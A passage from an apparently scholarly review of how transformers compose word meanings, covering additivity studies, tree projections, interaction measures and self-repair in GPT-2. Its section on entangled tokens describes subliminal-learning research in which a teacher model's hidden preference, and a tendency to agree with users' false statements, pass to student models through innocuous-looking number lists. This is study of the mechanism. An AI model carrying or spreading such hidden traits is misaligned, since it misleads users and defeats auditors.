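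Composition under this restriction can still reflect word order. In one experiment, plain addition could not distinguish a green square and a blue triangle from a green triangle and a blue square, so Andreas used Aθ + Bθ′, where A and B are learned matrices applied to the first and second part. *Should Semantic Vector Composition be Explicit?* (Widdows, Howell and Cohen, 2021) describes another method, shuffling a vector's coordinates, so that adding "wet" to a shuffled "fish" gives a different vector from adding "fish" to a shuffled "wet". In both methods, as in the earlier example of doubling the first noun, the parts do not interact.

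Andreas also tested whether phrases with a large error are idiomatic, using vectors for words and two-word phrases trained on 250 million words of news text. When the word vectors were combined by addition, the error correlated at −0.34 with people's ratings of how compositional the phrases were. The phrases with the lowest errors included "application form" and "research project", and those with the highest included "lip service" and "nest egg". We would expect this if a large error is a sign of non-compositional meaning.

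Frequency could explain some of that correlation. Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, point out that more frequent phrases also tend to get higher compositionality ratings in earlier datasets, including the one Andreas used. They therefore matched each idiom with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "sail under false colors" with "distribute among poor parishioners". They then predicted each phrase's vector from the vectors of its two halves in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2. The correlation between the accuracy of these predictions and human ratings ranged from −0.05 to 0.19. With the best of the eight sets of vectors, they could pick out the idiom in 60% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The models also differ from the one Andreas used, so the matching may not be the only reason for the weaker result.

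To choose the operation, Liu and Neubig compared several on 823,000 phrases from a parsed corpus. The best was usually a weighted sum of the two halves' vectors plus a constant vector. In BERT, the prediction for "green eggs and ham" was 12 times the vector for "green eggs", plus 20 times the vector for "and ham", plus the constant. A small neural network, which could have represented interactions between the halves, usually did no better. They dropped element-by-element multiplication because it did so badly.

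A low reconstruction error can also mean that a model's representations contain very little. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which one network described two objects in a code and the other tried to identify them from it. Pairs whose codes had lower errors showed a smaller drop in performance on new combinations (r = 0.50), but they also performed worse overall (r = 0.57). Some networks sent the same message for all objects, which is a trivially easy code to decompose. A low error wasn't necessary for handling new combinations either. Two pairs whose codes had errors of 4.30 and 2.96 earned similar rewards on unfamiliar objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

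### Additive structure in embeddings

Newer models offer better evidence for additive structure. Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, studied 8,956 English compound words, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring". They took vectors for each compound and its two parts from BERT and from commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They then tried to predict each compound's vector from the vectors of its parts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors.

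| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI Large | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Small neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |
| Element-by-element product | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |

Ridge regression accounted for the compounds best. It is a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Here it finds matrices A and B that bring Au + Bv close to the compound's vector, where u and v are the vectors of the parts. Like the operation Andreas used for ordered pairs, it has no interaction between the parts. Its average similarity for the three commercial models was 0.868, compared with 0.772 for simple addition.

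BERT's high scores are misleading because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar. Ridge regression reached about 0.83 for each commercial model and 0.50 for BERT on a measure of how clearly the predictions stood out from random pairs, where 1 is complete separation.

Ridge regression's advantage over addition may be inflated. Nagar and colleagues mention separate training and test words only for the neural network. If they tested the regression on the same compounds they fitted it to, some of its success could be overfitting, especially for OpenAI's vectors, which have 3,072 numbers each. Addition doesn't have this problem because it has nothing to fit.

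A high cosine similarity is also compatible with a lot of interaction. If two vectors of length 1 have a similarity of 0.868, the part of one perpendicular to the other has a length of √(1 − 0.868²), or about 0.50. For a similarity of 0.772, that length is about 0.64. In the experiments by Singhvi and colleagues, interactions in GPT-2 were also about half as long as the output. The two studies measured different vectors in different ways, but a remainder of about this size counted as evidence of additivity in one and of interaction in the other.

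Some evidence suggests that the remainder reflects meaning. For the commercial models, prediction accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.28 with people's ratings of how easily they could guess a compound's meaning from its parts. The correlation between accuracy and the compound's frequency was close to zero, so frequency is unlikely to explain this result. For BERT, the correlation with the ratings was slightly negative.

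Nagar and colleagues repeated the test with 10,000 invented compounds, such as "zoodough". Mistral's vectors for these were slightly more predictable than its vectors for real compounds. The team concluded that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. This doesn't follow, because the models had been trained on text with many real compounds and could have learned from those how to treat new ones. An untrained model with the same architecture would be a better comparison.

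Guo and colleagues' main experiment used 2,458 sentences from dialogues, each labelled with the concepts it mentions, such as "location" or "genre". They averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which gave one average vector for each of 90 combinations. They then left out one combination at a time, fitted a vector for each concept using the remaining combinations, and added up the relevant concept vectors to predict the left-out combination's average vector. As a control, they shuffled the labels.

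| | Cosine similarity | With shuffled labels | Correct combination among the five nearest | With shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

This tests reuse directly, because the concept vectors have to predict a combination that was not used to fit them. But the concepts are closer to topics than to words. A sum of vectors for "location" and "genre" can show that a sentence mentions a place and a type of film, but not how the sentence relates them. Averaging over sentences may also cancel out interactions that vary with the wording. For SBERT and Llama 2, each sentence vector was an average of token vectors, which may also favour additive results.

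The team also tested versions of BERT saved during training. In the untrained network, predictions were barely more similar to the real vectors than predictions from shuffled labels were (0.9884 against 0.9882). After 20,000 training steps, the similarities were 0.879 and 0.772, and the team concluded that additive generalisation emerges from training. Yet the untrained network already placed the correct combination among the five nearest 44% of the time, the same rate as after a million steps, compared with about 6% for guessing. Some of the additive structure was therefore present before the model had learned any language, perhaps because sentences about the same topics share words, which would be a poor reason to say that a model composes meanings.

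The comparison between layers also depends on the measure. In SBERT, similarity fell from 0.941 to 0.776 at the final layer, which Guo and colleagues describe as a decline in compositionality. But similarity for shuffled labels fell further, from 0.827 to 0.487, so the gap between real and shuffled labels more than doubled.

### Adjectives that depend on the noun

Adding vectors works well for colour words. Nagar and colleagues combined 25 adjectives with 25 nouns, including unlikely pairs such as "metal papaya", and simple addition reached a similarity of 0.921 for Google's embeddings. In Google's and Mistral's embeddings, the vector for "red ball" was generally closer to the sum of "red" and "ball" than to the vector for "ball is red-colored".

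Other adjectives contribute something different to each noun. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. If "small" means small for a thing of that kind, a single rule can cover both elephants and ants, so the word's meaning is compositional even though its effect depends on the noun. A model with no interaction between "small" and the noun would get such cases wrong. The list Nagar and colleagues used includes "small" and "tall", but cosine similarity can't show whether a phrase's vector supports the right inferences.

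Dhar and colleagues tested such inferences by comparing models' answers with their hidden vectors, and found the vectors more reliable. Besides questions like the elephant one, they used sentence pairs such as "The alleged thief was arrested" and "The thief was arrested", where the first does not imply the second. The information in the vectors was usually clearest in the middle layers. Larger models did not always answer better. On the sentence pairs, Qwen2.5-Coder scored 77.6 with seven billion parameters and 12.6 with 14 billion, although the higher score may again come from giving nearly the same answer to every question.

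The gap between vectors and answers is a reason not to infer compositional behaviour from additive embeddings. It does not show that the embedding studies are wrong about additivity, because Dhar and colleagues tested the vectors for something else. A classifier can succeed whenever the answer is easy to extract, whether the vector for a phrase is the sum of its parts or the result of a long series of interactions. They also reject the requirement that a phrase's meaning must come only from its immediate parts. They argue that a model could draw on the wider context, instead of building phrases locally, and still compute meanings compositionally.

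### Tree projections

Other researchers treat the independence of a phrase's vectors from the wider context as the best sign of composition. In *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) expect that a model whose vectors for "red apples" depend heavily on the rest of the sentence will do badly when the phrase appears in a new context.

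To measure this dependence, they run a transformer on a sentence and add up its final vectors for the words in a phrase. They then repeat this while blocking attention from the phrase to the words outside it. The distance between the two sums is small if the phrase's vector depends little on its surroundings. They measure this distance for every possible phrase and search for the tree whose phrases have the lowest total distance, which they call the tree projection. A model that used no context would have low distances for every tree, so the final score is the difference in total distance between the tree projection and an average tree.

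This standard differs from additivity. The team compare the transformer with a network that builds sentences up a tree, using a neural network to combine the two parts at each step. Those parts can interact in any way, and only influence from outside the phrase counts against the model. In another respect the standard is stricter than additivity, because a context that added the same vector to every phrase would count as an influence, although its interaction with the phrases would be zero.

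Murty and colleagues trained eight small transformers on three tasks, such as translating sentences into logical formulas. Seven became more tree-like during training. The researchers also tested how adding noise to one word affected another word's vector. In six of the transformers, the vector changed more when the noisy word was in the same phrase than when it was equally far away but outside the phrase. This difference disappeared when the researchers used phrases from random trees.

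The results on generalisation support the reuse argument. On two tasks, the team compared versions of a four-layer model saved at different points in training. A version's tree score predicted its accuracy on new combinations better than its accuracy on familiar kinds of input did. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making a model more tree-like would improve its generalisation.

The results may not apply to language models. When the team trained transformers to predict hidden words instead, as BERT does, none learned trees that came closer to the true grammar, although the datasets were small. In the main experiments, the team blocked attention to outside words only from a certain layer onwards, and chose that layer by how well the resulting trees matched the grammar. This choice may explain some of the agreement with grammar.

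A high score also does not show that a model built its phrases from reusable parts. The proof behind the method allows the tree network to be large enough to produce a separate, arbitrary vector for each phrase. A transformer that had memorised "red apples" and "kick the bucket" as wholes could therefore score perfectly, as long as each phrase's vector did not change with the surrounding words.

### Interaction asymmetry

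Tree projections allow interaction inside a unit but not across its boundary. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) mathematically formalizes a similar idea, that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, the front and back of a car must move together for it to remain a car, but the car can move without changing the buildings around it.

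This framework describes the world with a generator, a function f that turns hidden variables into an observation, such as an image. The variables are grouped into slots, one for each concept. The complexity of the interaction between two variables, zᵢ and zⱼ, depends on which derivatives of f are zero.

| Interaction between zᵢ and zⱼ | Condition on every output of f | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
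| None | (∂f/∂zᵢ)(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 | The variables never affect the same output |
| At most first-order | ∂²f/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 | They can affect the same output, but their effects add up |
| At most second-order | Every third derivative involving both is 0 | One can change the effect of the other, but only in a simple way |

"At most first-order interaction" here has the unusual meaning that f is additive in the two variables, so their interaction, as measured by the four-run difference, is zero.

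The principle holds if, for some number n, variables in different slots have at most nth-order interaction, but no slot can be divided into two parts with interaction that low between them. For example, the output f = z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ has one slot containing z₁ and z₂ and another containing z₃ and z₄. The variables interact within slots, since ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₂ is 1, but not across them, since ∂²f/∂z₁∂z₃ is 0.

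Whether the parts of a slot interact depends on how we describe the slot. If u = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/2, then z₁z₂ equals u² − v², which is additive in u and v, so the same information now comes in two parts that do not interact. To rule this out, Brady and colleagues require the interaction within a slot to remain under every such change of coordinates. A generator needs more than one output of this kind to meet the requirement.

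They prove two theorems for n up to 2 and conjecture that both hold for larger n. The first concerns a model that learns to reconstruct observations from its own slots. Suppose the generator is smooth, invertible and follows the principle, and certain further conditions hold on its derivatives and on the range of the data. If the model is also smooth and invertible, and has at most nth-order interaction between its slots, then each slot will capture exactly one concept.

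The second theorem covers new combinations of slot values that a model has seen separately. The model will be correct for all of them if it has separated the concepts in the observations it has seen, and if both it and the generator have at most nth-order interaction between slots everywhere. This resembles the argument about the 19 sentences. When n is 1, the generator is a sum of functions, one for each slot, so a model can learn each slot's contribution separately. When n is 2, the generator can also contain products of variables from different slots. These products are interactions, but their form is simple enough to learn from a limited range of examples, so the model still generalises. Even in this theory, then, a model can recombine familiar parts that interact, provided the interaction is limited.

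The theorems concern a generator of observations and a model that inverts it, not a trained language model. Words are discrete, and no one has shown that English text comes from a smooth, invertible function of separate concepts. The second theorem also assumes that the model's interactions stay limited on combinations it has never seen, which training doesn't guarantee. Brady and colleagues tested only whether a transformer could separate objects in artificial images and left tests of new combinations for later work.

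### Interaction as a sign of belonging to one unit

The principle could reconcile the findings on grammar and idioms. A modifier and its noun belong to the same phrase, and the words of an idiom belong to the same concept. If interaction is higher within a unit than across its boundaries, that would explain both results without treating one as composition and the other as its opposite. The noise experiment by Murty and colleagues also fits, since words depended more on others in the same phrase than on words outside it.

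However, the principle applies only loosely to Singhvi and colleagues' results, because it is about the complexity of interactions and they measured the size of interactions. For ordinary values, the function 100z₁z₂ has a much larger interaction than 0.01z₁z₂z₃, but 0.01z₁z₂z₃ is more complex by Brady and colleagues' definition.

The pieces of a single word are harder to explain, because in XLM-RoBERTa they interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. Negation is also hard to explain, because "not" interacts strongly with adjectives even though they express quite separate concepts. We could call "not good" a unit, but the explanation becomes circular if any two words that interact count as a unit. It needs an independent way to identify units, such as a parse or people's judgements.

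Even with such a test, the explanation would mean that neither side could use interaction as evidence. High interaction would show only that words belong together, not how the model arrived at their meaning.

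## The view that interaction is often a by-product of the architecture

On every text, several basic operations in a transformer make the effect of one input depend on the other inputs, whether or not the words belong together. Levine and colleagues' proof about separation rank, for example, covers nearly all networks with random weights as well as trained ones. In Singhvi and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2's average score was still about 0.5 for words six positions apart. A researcher who finds that two words interact therefore needs to know how much interaction the architecture would have produced anyway.

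### Products of queries and keys

To decide how much one position attends to another, a transformer computes a query vector from the vector x at the first position and a key vector from the vector y at the second. It multiplies the two number by number and adds up the results:

score = (W_Q x) · (W_K y),

where W_Q and W_K are matrices learned in training. Since the score is a product, x and y generally interact when both differ from their baselines. An attention head may use this product to match an adjective to its noun. It may also use it to find an earlier copy of the same word, which doesn't require combining any meanings.

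The vector at each position is a sum of results from earlier layers, and these results can interact too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a position attends to itself and every vector is a single number. If x is 3, W_Q is 4 and W_K is 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the score is their product, 180. If one earlier component supplied 1 of the 3 and another supplied 2, the score would be 4 × 5 = 20 with only the first, 8 × 10 = 80 with only the second and 0 with neither. Their interaction is therefore 180 − 20 − 80 + 0 = 80. The two components may have nothing in common except that they wrote to the same position.

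### Attention weights that sum to one

The softmax turns the attention scores into weights that sum to one, so more weight for one token means less for the others. Suppose a head gives equal weight to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0, and a researcher wants to measure the interaction between the first two. She could delete tokens, so that the remaining ones share all the weight, or replace each with a token that has the same weight and a value of 0.

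| First two tokens | Output with deletion | Output with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| second only | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| both | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Interaction | −1/3 | 0 |

The head computes a plain average in both columns, but the tokens interact only with deletion. Even the third token, whose value is 0, then interacts with the first. The output is 2/3 with all three tokens, 1 without the third, 1/2 without the first, and 1 with the second token alone, so the interaction is 2/3 − 1 − 1/2 + 1 = 1/6.

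The effect is larger when a head attends to two tokens that carry the same information. Edin and colleagues consider three tokens with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. Knocking out the score of either the first or the second token alone moves its weight to the other, so the output remains 1. Knocking out both scores moves the weight to the third token, so the output falls to 0. The interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

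They call this "attention self-repair" and show that it also misleads methods based on derivatives. Let s_j be the weight on token j and g_j the rate at which the model's output changes with that weight. The output then changes with the token's score a_j at the rate

∂z/∂a_j = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k).

If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, every important term in the sum is zero. The derivative suggests that none of these tokens matters, although together they determine the output.

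Edin and colleagues searched for such cases among the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models. They found some in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, knocking out the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than their separate effects would predict. A prompt that mentions Paris twice could therefore show a strong interaction between the two mentions simply because a head can get the city from either one.

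### Normalisation

At several points, a transformer rescales the vector at each position according to its overall size. The contribution of one component then depends on the size of everything else in the vector.

For example, suppose a model divides a vector by its length, and a later layer reads only the first number of the result. Before the division, input A contributes 3 to the first number, and the rest of the model contributes 4 to the second. The length is 5, so the layer reads 3/5, or 0.6. Input B contributes 12 to the third number, which the layer doesn't read, but this increases the length to 13, so the layer now reads 3/13, or about 0.23. Without A, the layer reads 0 whether or not B is present. The interaction is therefore 0.23 − 0.6 − 0 + 0 = −0.37, even though B has no effect on its own.

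### Feedforward layers and superposition

A feedforward neuron takes a weighted sum of the vector at its position and applies a nonlinear function. Let A and B each be 1 when the corresponding input is present and 0 when it is absent. A neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is 1. Many recent models also multiply two such sums. In the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models studied in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), each neuron's activation is σ(g) × u, where g and u are different weighted sums of the same vector and σ is a nonlinear function. Any input that affects g can therefore change the effect of any input that affects u.

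Which inputs a neuron combines depends partly on how the model stores information. Researchers think that language models represent many more features than their vectors have dimensions, where a feature is something like "this text is in French" or "this word names an animal". If so, the features' directions have to partly overlap, which is called superposition.

Overlap alone doesn't cause interaction. If a layer that detects feature A also picks up 30% of feature B, it computes A + 0.3B, which is additive. But suppose a neuron computes ReLU(A + 0.3B − 1), and each feature equals 1 when active. Neither feature activates the neuron alone, but both together produce an output of 0.3, so the interaction is 0.3 even if B is irrelevant to the neuron's function.

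Transformers whose features don't overlap give some idea of how much this matters. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) applied the four-run difference inside models. Their two "inputs" were the output of one component and everything that reaches later layers by another route. To change an input, they gave it the value it would have on a different prompt rather than removing it.

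Tracr is a tool that translates a written program directly into a transformer's weights. It gives each variable of the program its own part of the vector, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. In 99 of the 129 small Tracr transformers tested, every interaction was below 0.00001. A transformer can therefore carry out a program with almost no interaction of this kind, even though it uses attention and feedforward layers.

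The team also proved that an interaction is at most the product of three quantities: how far the component's output moves between the two prompts, how far everything else moves, and how curved the rest of the computation is. A large score may therefore mean only that the two prompts were very different. In GPT-2, interactions grew roughly in proportion to the distance between a component's original and replacement values.

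### Redundancy and self-repair

Two inputs also interact when either is enough to produce the output. Language models seem to contain a lot of this kind of redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

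Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also found self-repair after disabling single attention heads in models of various families and sizes. Later components usually restored only part of a head's direct effect, but sometimes overcorrected. The amount restored varied greatly between prompts.

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the logit of "Mary" exceeded that of "John". Disabling all three name movers reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their own contribution. Disabling the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects would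 predict.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look the same as an irrelevant head in the intact model. They therefore rank heads by how much each head's effect grows after disabling the name movers. This growth comes from all interactions between a head and the name movers, including interactions with several name movers at once. The ranking placed a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

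Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling only the 26 heads in GPT-2 known to be involved in the task reduced the margin by 4.75, more than the 3.68 reduction from disabling all 144 heads. With those 26 disabled, the other 118 heads push the model towards the wrong name, although they help when the 26 are working.

This matters for interaction between words because removing a word also changes the input to many components. But compensation doesn't always make words interact. Suppose two words each add 1 to a signal. In one model, a later component always subtracts 30% of the signal. In another, a backup component adds 0.6 whenever the signal is below 1.5.

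| Words present | Signal | Constant subtraction | Backup that switches on |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| one | 1 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| both | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Both models lose less than the full signal when a word is removed, but only the backup makes the words interact. So it matters which kind of compensation real models use.

Ahmad and colleagues argue for the first kind. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in one fact. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the signal for the answer. They then changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on one statement to those on the other, and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

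Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded roughly linearly. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the response at steps in between, with R² values from 0.65 to 0.91. Most of the 68 opposed the main neurons, and they already did so in the intact model. They appeared to switch on when the main neurons were disabled only because this removed what they were opposing.

Setting a neuron to zero, a common way of disabling it, can be misleading. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the neutral point is 4. Zero is then further in the "false" direction than the false statement's own value. The straight-line rule holds only between 2 and 6, so setting the neuron to zero may produce interactions that don't occur on ordinary text.

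The evidence doesn't support a single explanation for all self-repair. Ahmad and colleagues' main experiments covered one task, and only seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test on the name task followed the rule. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the heads usually described as backups had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. When the name movers were disabled, another head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and one head switched from hurting the model's performance to helping it.

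Rushing and Nanda identify normalisation as one cause of self-repair. Disabling a component usually shrinks the vector, and rescaling then amplifies everything else. But this is probably not the main cause in the two tasks described here. When Gong and colleagues prevented the rescaling, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, and Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to rescaling.

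### Interactions between internal features

Input-level scores combine all these sources of interaction into one number. Measuring interactions between a model's internal features could help to separate them.

Attention scores are especially suited to this because they divide exactly into pairs of features. If x is a sum of features with strengths u_i and directions d_i, and y is a sum of features with strengths v_j and directions e_j, then

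score = Σ_i Σ_j u_i v_j (W_Q d_i) · (W_K e_j).

Each term shows how much a pair of features, one at each position, contributes to the attention score between the two positions. A large term for "adjective" and "noun" would suggest something different from a large term for "name" and "same name". The score determines where a head attends, but it doesn't show what information the head then moves or how later layers use it.

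*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies interactions in feedforward layers. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe another model's activations, across many layers at once, as a sum of a few features from a long list. For each neuron, the researchers identified the feature with the strongest influence, then scored every other feature by the strength of its effect on that neuron multiplied by the size of the neuron's output. Grouping features by these scores produced clusters with related meanings, so the interactions were not just random interference.

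This score is quicker to compute than the STII, but it measures something different. Suppose two features add 3 and 2 to a ReLU neuron that is already active. The neuron's output rises by 5, so the features are additive and their STII is zero. The new score would still be positive because a second feature affected the neuron. In experiments, removing features according to either measure still had broadly similar effects.

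The amount of interaction also depends on which features the crosscoder finds. In a small model trained on children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total influence on a neuron, on average. By training crosscoders with a penalty for interaction, the researchers could raise this share to 60% while describing the activations almost equally well. With a stronger penalty, keeping only the strongest feature for each neuron preserved 63% of the full description's performance in the layer they examined, compared with 10% without the penalty. The language model was the same in each case, so much of the original interaction came from how the researchers had divided its activations into features.

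Baniecki and colleagues remove input tokens and also use information from inside the model. Their directional scores can start from any method of assigning credit, including one that follows attention. In their small transformer for adding integers, the minus sign increased the credit given to the 5 by 5.38, while the 5 reduced the credit given to the minus sign by 1.95. These numbers again depend on the method of assigning credit.

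### Entangled tokens

The word "entanglement" has a different meaning in research on subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it generate lists of numbers. They then train a "student" model on the lists, and the student sometimes comes to prefer owls too, although the lists never mention them.

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, proposed that certain tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but its vectors have only thousands of dimensions. The output vectors of different tokens therefore can't all be at right angles. The logit of a token is the product of its output vector and the final residual stream. If the model moves the residual stream by a small amount η along the output vector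 for "owl", the logit for "087" changes by

η (u_owl · u_087),

which is positive if the two output vectors point in partly similar directions. On this account, a teacher that likes owls generates "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to generate "087" also becomes more likely to say "owl".

This kind of entanglement connects two outputs, not two inputs, and the formula is linear, so it doesn't imply any interaction in the sense of the four-run difference. It still shows how a model can link two tokens without combining their meanings, since "owl" and "087" have no meaning in common.

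Zur and colleagues tested the idea by telling a Qwen model that it loved a certain number and then asking for its favourite animal. The number "087" moved "owl" from a probability of 1% into the five most likely answers, and "23" raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. The method worked for 12 of 18 animals. In a separate test on GPT-4.1 nano, excluding low-probability tokens from the training data reduced the success rate of subliminal learning from 60% to about 28%. The researchers concluded that such tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

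Commenters on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that the experiments didn't measure whether the output vectors overlapped. One noted that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a shortage of dimensions needn't produce strong links. In 4,000 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between random vectors is about 0.016. Another commenter pointed to an earlier result in which shuffling the numbers in the training data greatly weakened the effect. This suggests that the order of the numbers matters as well as which numbers appear.

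Velmurugan (2026), in *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, later measured the similarity between the output vectors for 18 animals and 1,110 numbers. It predicted which numbers promoted which animals, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.188 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.108 in one with 70 billion. In the larger model, copying the internal state from one number prompt to another halfway through the layers usually transferred the first number's effect on the animal, but copying at the same relative depth in the smaller model had almost no effect. A number's effect therefore depends on the computation in the layers as well as the fixed output vectors.

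Overlapping output vectors can still cause a preference to spread from a teacher model to its students. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students to match a teacher's outputs while excluding the name that the teacher preferred. The students' probability for that name still rose to 0.40 on average. Making the name's output vector perpendicular to those of its neighbours almost eliminated the effect, while a random change of the same size did not. But a tendency to agree with users' false statements spread mainly through the rest of the network.

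Other results are hard to explain by output vectors alone. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect appeared when they trained a student with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, but disappeared when they trained all of the weights. It also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training only the input vectors for tokens produced a stronger effect than training only the output vectors. Entangled output vectors are therefore one way preferences can spread, but probably not the main one in the original experiments with numbers.

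### General mechanisms can still combine meanings

We can't tell what a model uses interaction for just from how it arises. If a transformer combines meanings, it must use attention, normalisation and feedforward layers, because it has no other operations. The same operations that cause interaction between unrelated inputs could also apply a verb to its object or "not" to an adjective.

Let s be the sentiment of an adjective, and let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 otherwise. One gated neuron could compute (1 − n)s, which passes on the sentiment only when "not" is absent. Another could compute ns, and the next matrix could subtract the second output from the first. The result is (1 − 2n)s, which reverses the sentiment of any adjective when "not" is present. This would be compositional processing using the ordinary multiplications of a gated feedforward layer.

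The Tracr models support this reply. Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain that when Tracr keeps variables separate, an interaction can appear only if some operation uses the replaced value together with something else that changed, such as by comparing two counts. In such a model, a nonzero interaction shows where the program combines information. Interaction is a poor guide to composition in ordinary models partly because their features overlap, which adds interactions unrelated to the task.

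Even so, interactions in GPT-2 reflected the functions of its heads on the name task. Heads that detect repeated names or find earlier tokens had almost no effect alone but interacted positively with the rest of the model. This makes sense because the model has to detect that "John" appears twice before it can identify "Mary" as the answer. Gong and colleagues also found that the backups responded to the loss of specific heads. When they disabled other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, their method did no better than chance at finding the backups.

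But the sign of an interaction wasn't enough to identify a head's function, because two heads that promote the wrong name also had positive interactions with the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret the scores because other researchers had already worked out what most of the heads do in the name task, which hasn't been done for most tasks. The name task also involves tracking repeated words, so the results don't show that GPT-2 combines the meanings of words in a phrase.

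The architecture can produce interaction by itself, which is a reason for experiments on words to compare interactions rather than look for nonzero ones. Running the same test on an untrained copy of a model would show how much interaction its operations produce before it has learned any language. Singhvi and colleagues' comparison of idioms with other pairs at the same distance also helps, since every pair passes through the same operations.

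Redundancy could still affect idioms more than other phrases. If either "break" or "leg" alone can produce the idiomatic meaning in the model, the second word adds little. The interaction is then negative, but Singhvi and colleagues measured its length, so it would still score high. If the idiomatic meaning appears only when both words are present, the interaction should be positive, as it is for "hot" and "dog" with the logit of "mustard". Measuring the interaction on the logit of a word that fits only the idiomatic meaning, and keeping its sign, would help distinguish the two cases.

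## The view that composition depends on structure and reuse

On a view that goes back to debates of the late 1980s, a system is compositional if it applies an operation to parts and uses the same operation and the same kinds of parts in other wholes. The size of the interaction between inputs does not show whether a system does this, because a compositional system can produce a large interaction or none, and so can a system that has stored every phrase separately. For example, a gated neuron can reverse the sentiment of any adjective that follows "not", but the same kind of neuron can also combine two unrelated inputs.

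### Constituents and phrase books

In the 1980s, many psychologists began to model the mind with neural networks, an approach called connectionism. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which compared two simple machines that infer A from "A & B".

The first machine, called Classical, writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form "P & Q" appears, the machine writes P. The expression "A & B" contains "A" as a part, and the rule applies to any expression of that form, however long. For example, the machine writes "A or B or C" when "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" appears. The second machine is a network with one node labelled "A & B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first node activates the second. The label "A & B" contains the letter A, but the node it labels does not contain the node labelled "A". The network would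 run the same way with any other labels.

Both machines give the same answer, but only the first will also handle "C & D" automatically. The network needs another pair of nodes and another connection, and nothing in its design guarantees that it has them. It could draw the inference from premises with one, three or five parts and fail with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that people's abilities don't have gaps like this. Someone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who had memorised an English phrase book might know only one of them. They call this property systematicity, and explain it by arguing that the two sentences have the same parts and that each part contributes about the same thing to both.

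This last condition requires a word to supply the same meaning to the rule that combines it with others, not to change the output by the same amount each time. It therefore differs from the argument that interaction is evidence against composition. A good book is good to read and a good rest leaves you refreshed, but Fodor and Pylyshyn suggest that "good" in both phrases means roughly "answers to the relevant interest in things of this kind". As with "small" in "small elephant", the meaning is constant although its effect depends on the noun. We can even partly understand "a good flurg" without knowing what flurgs are. "Kick" and "bucket" don't supply their usual meanings in "kick the bucket", so Fodor and Pylyshyn treat the idiom as an exception and "brown cow" as the normal case.

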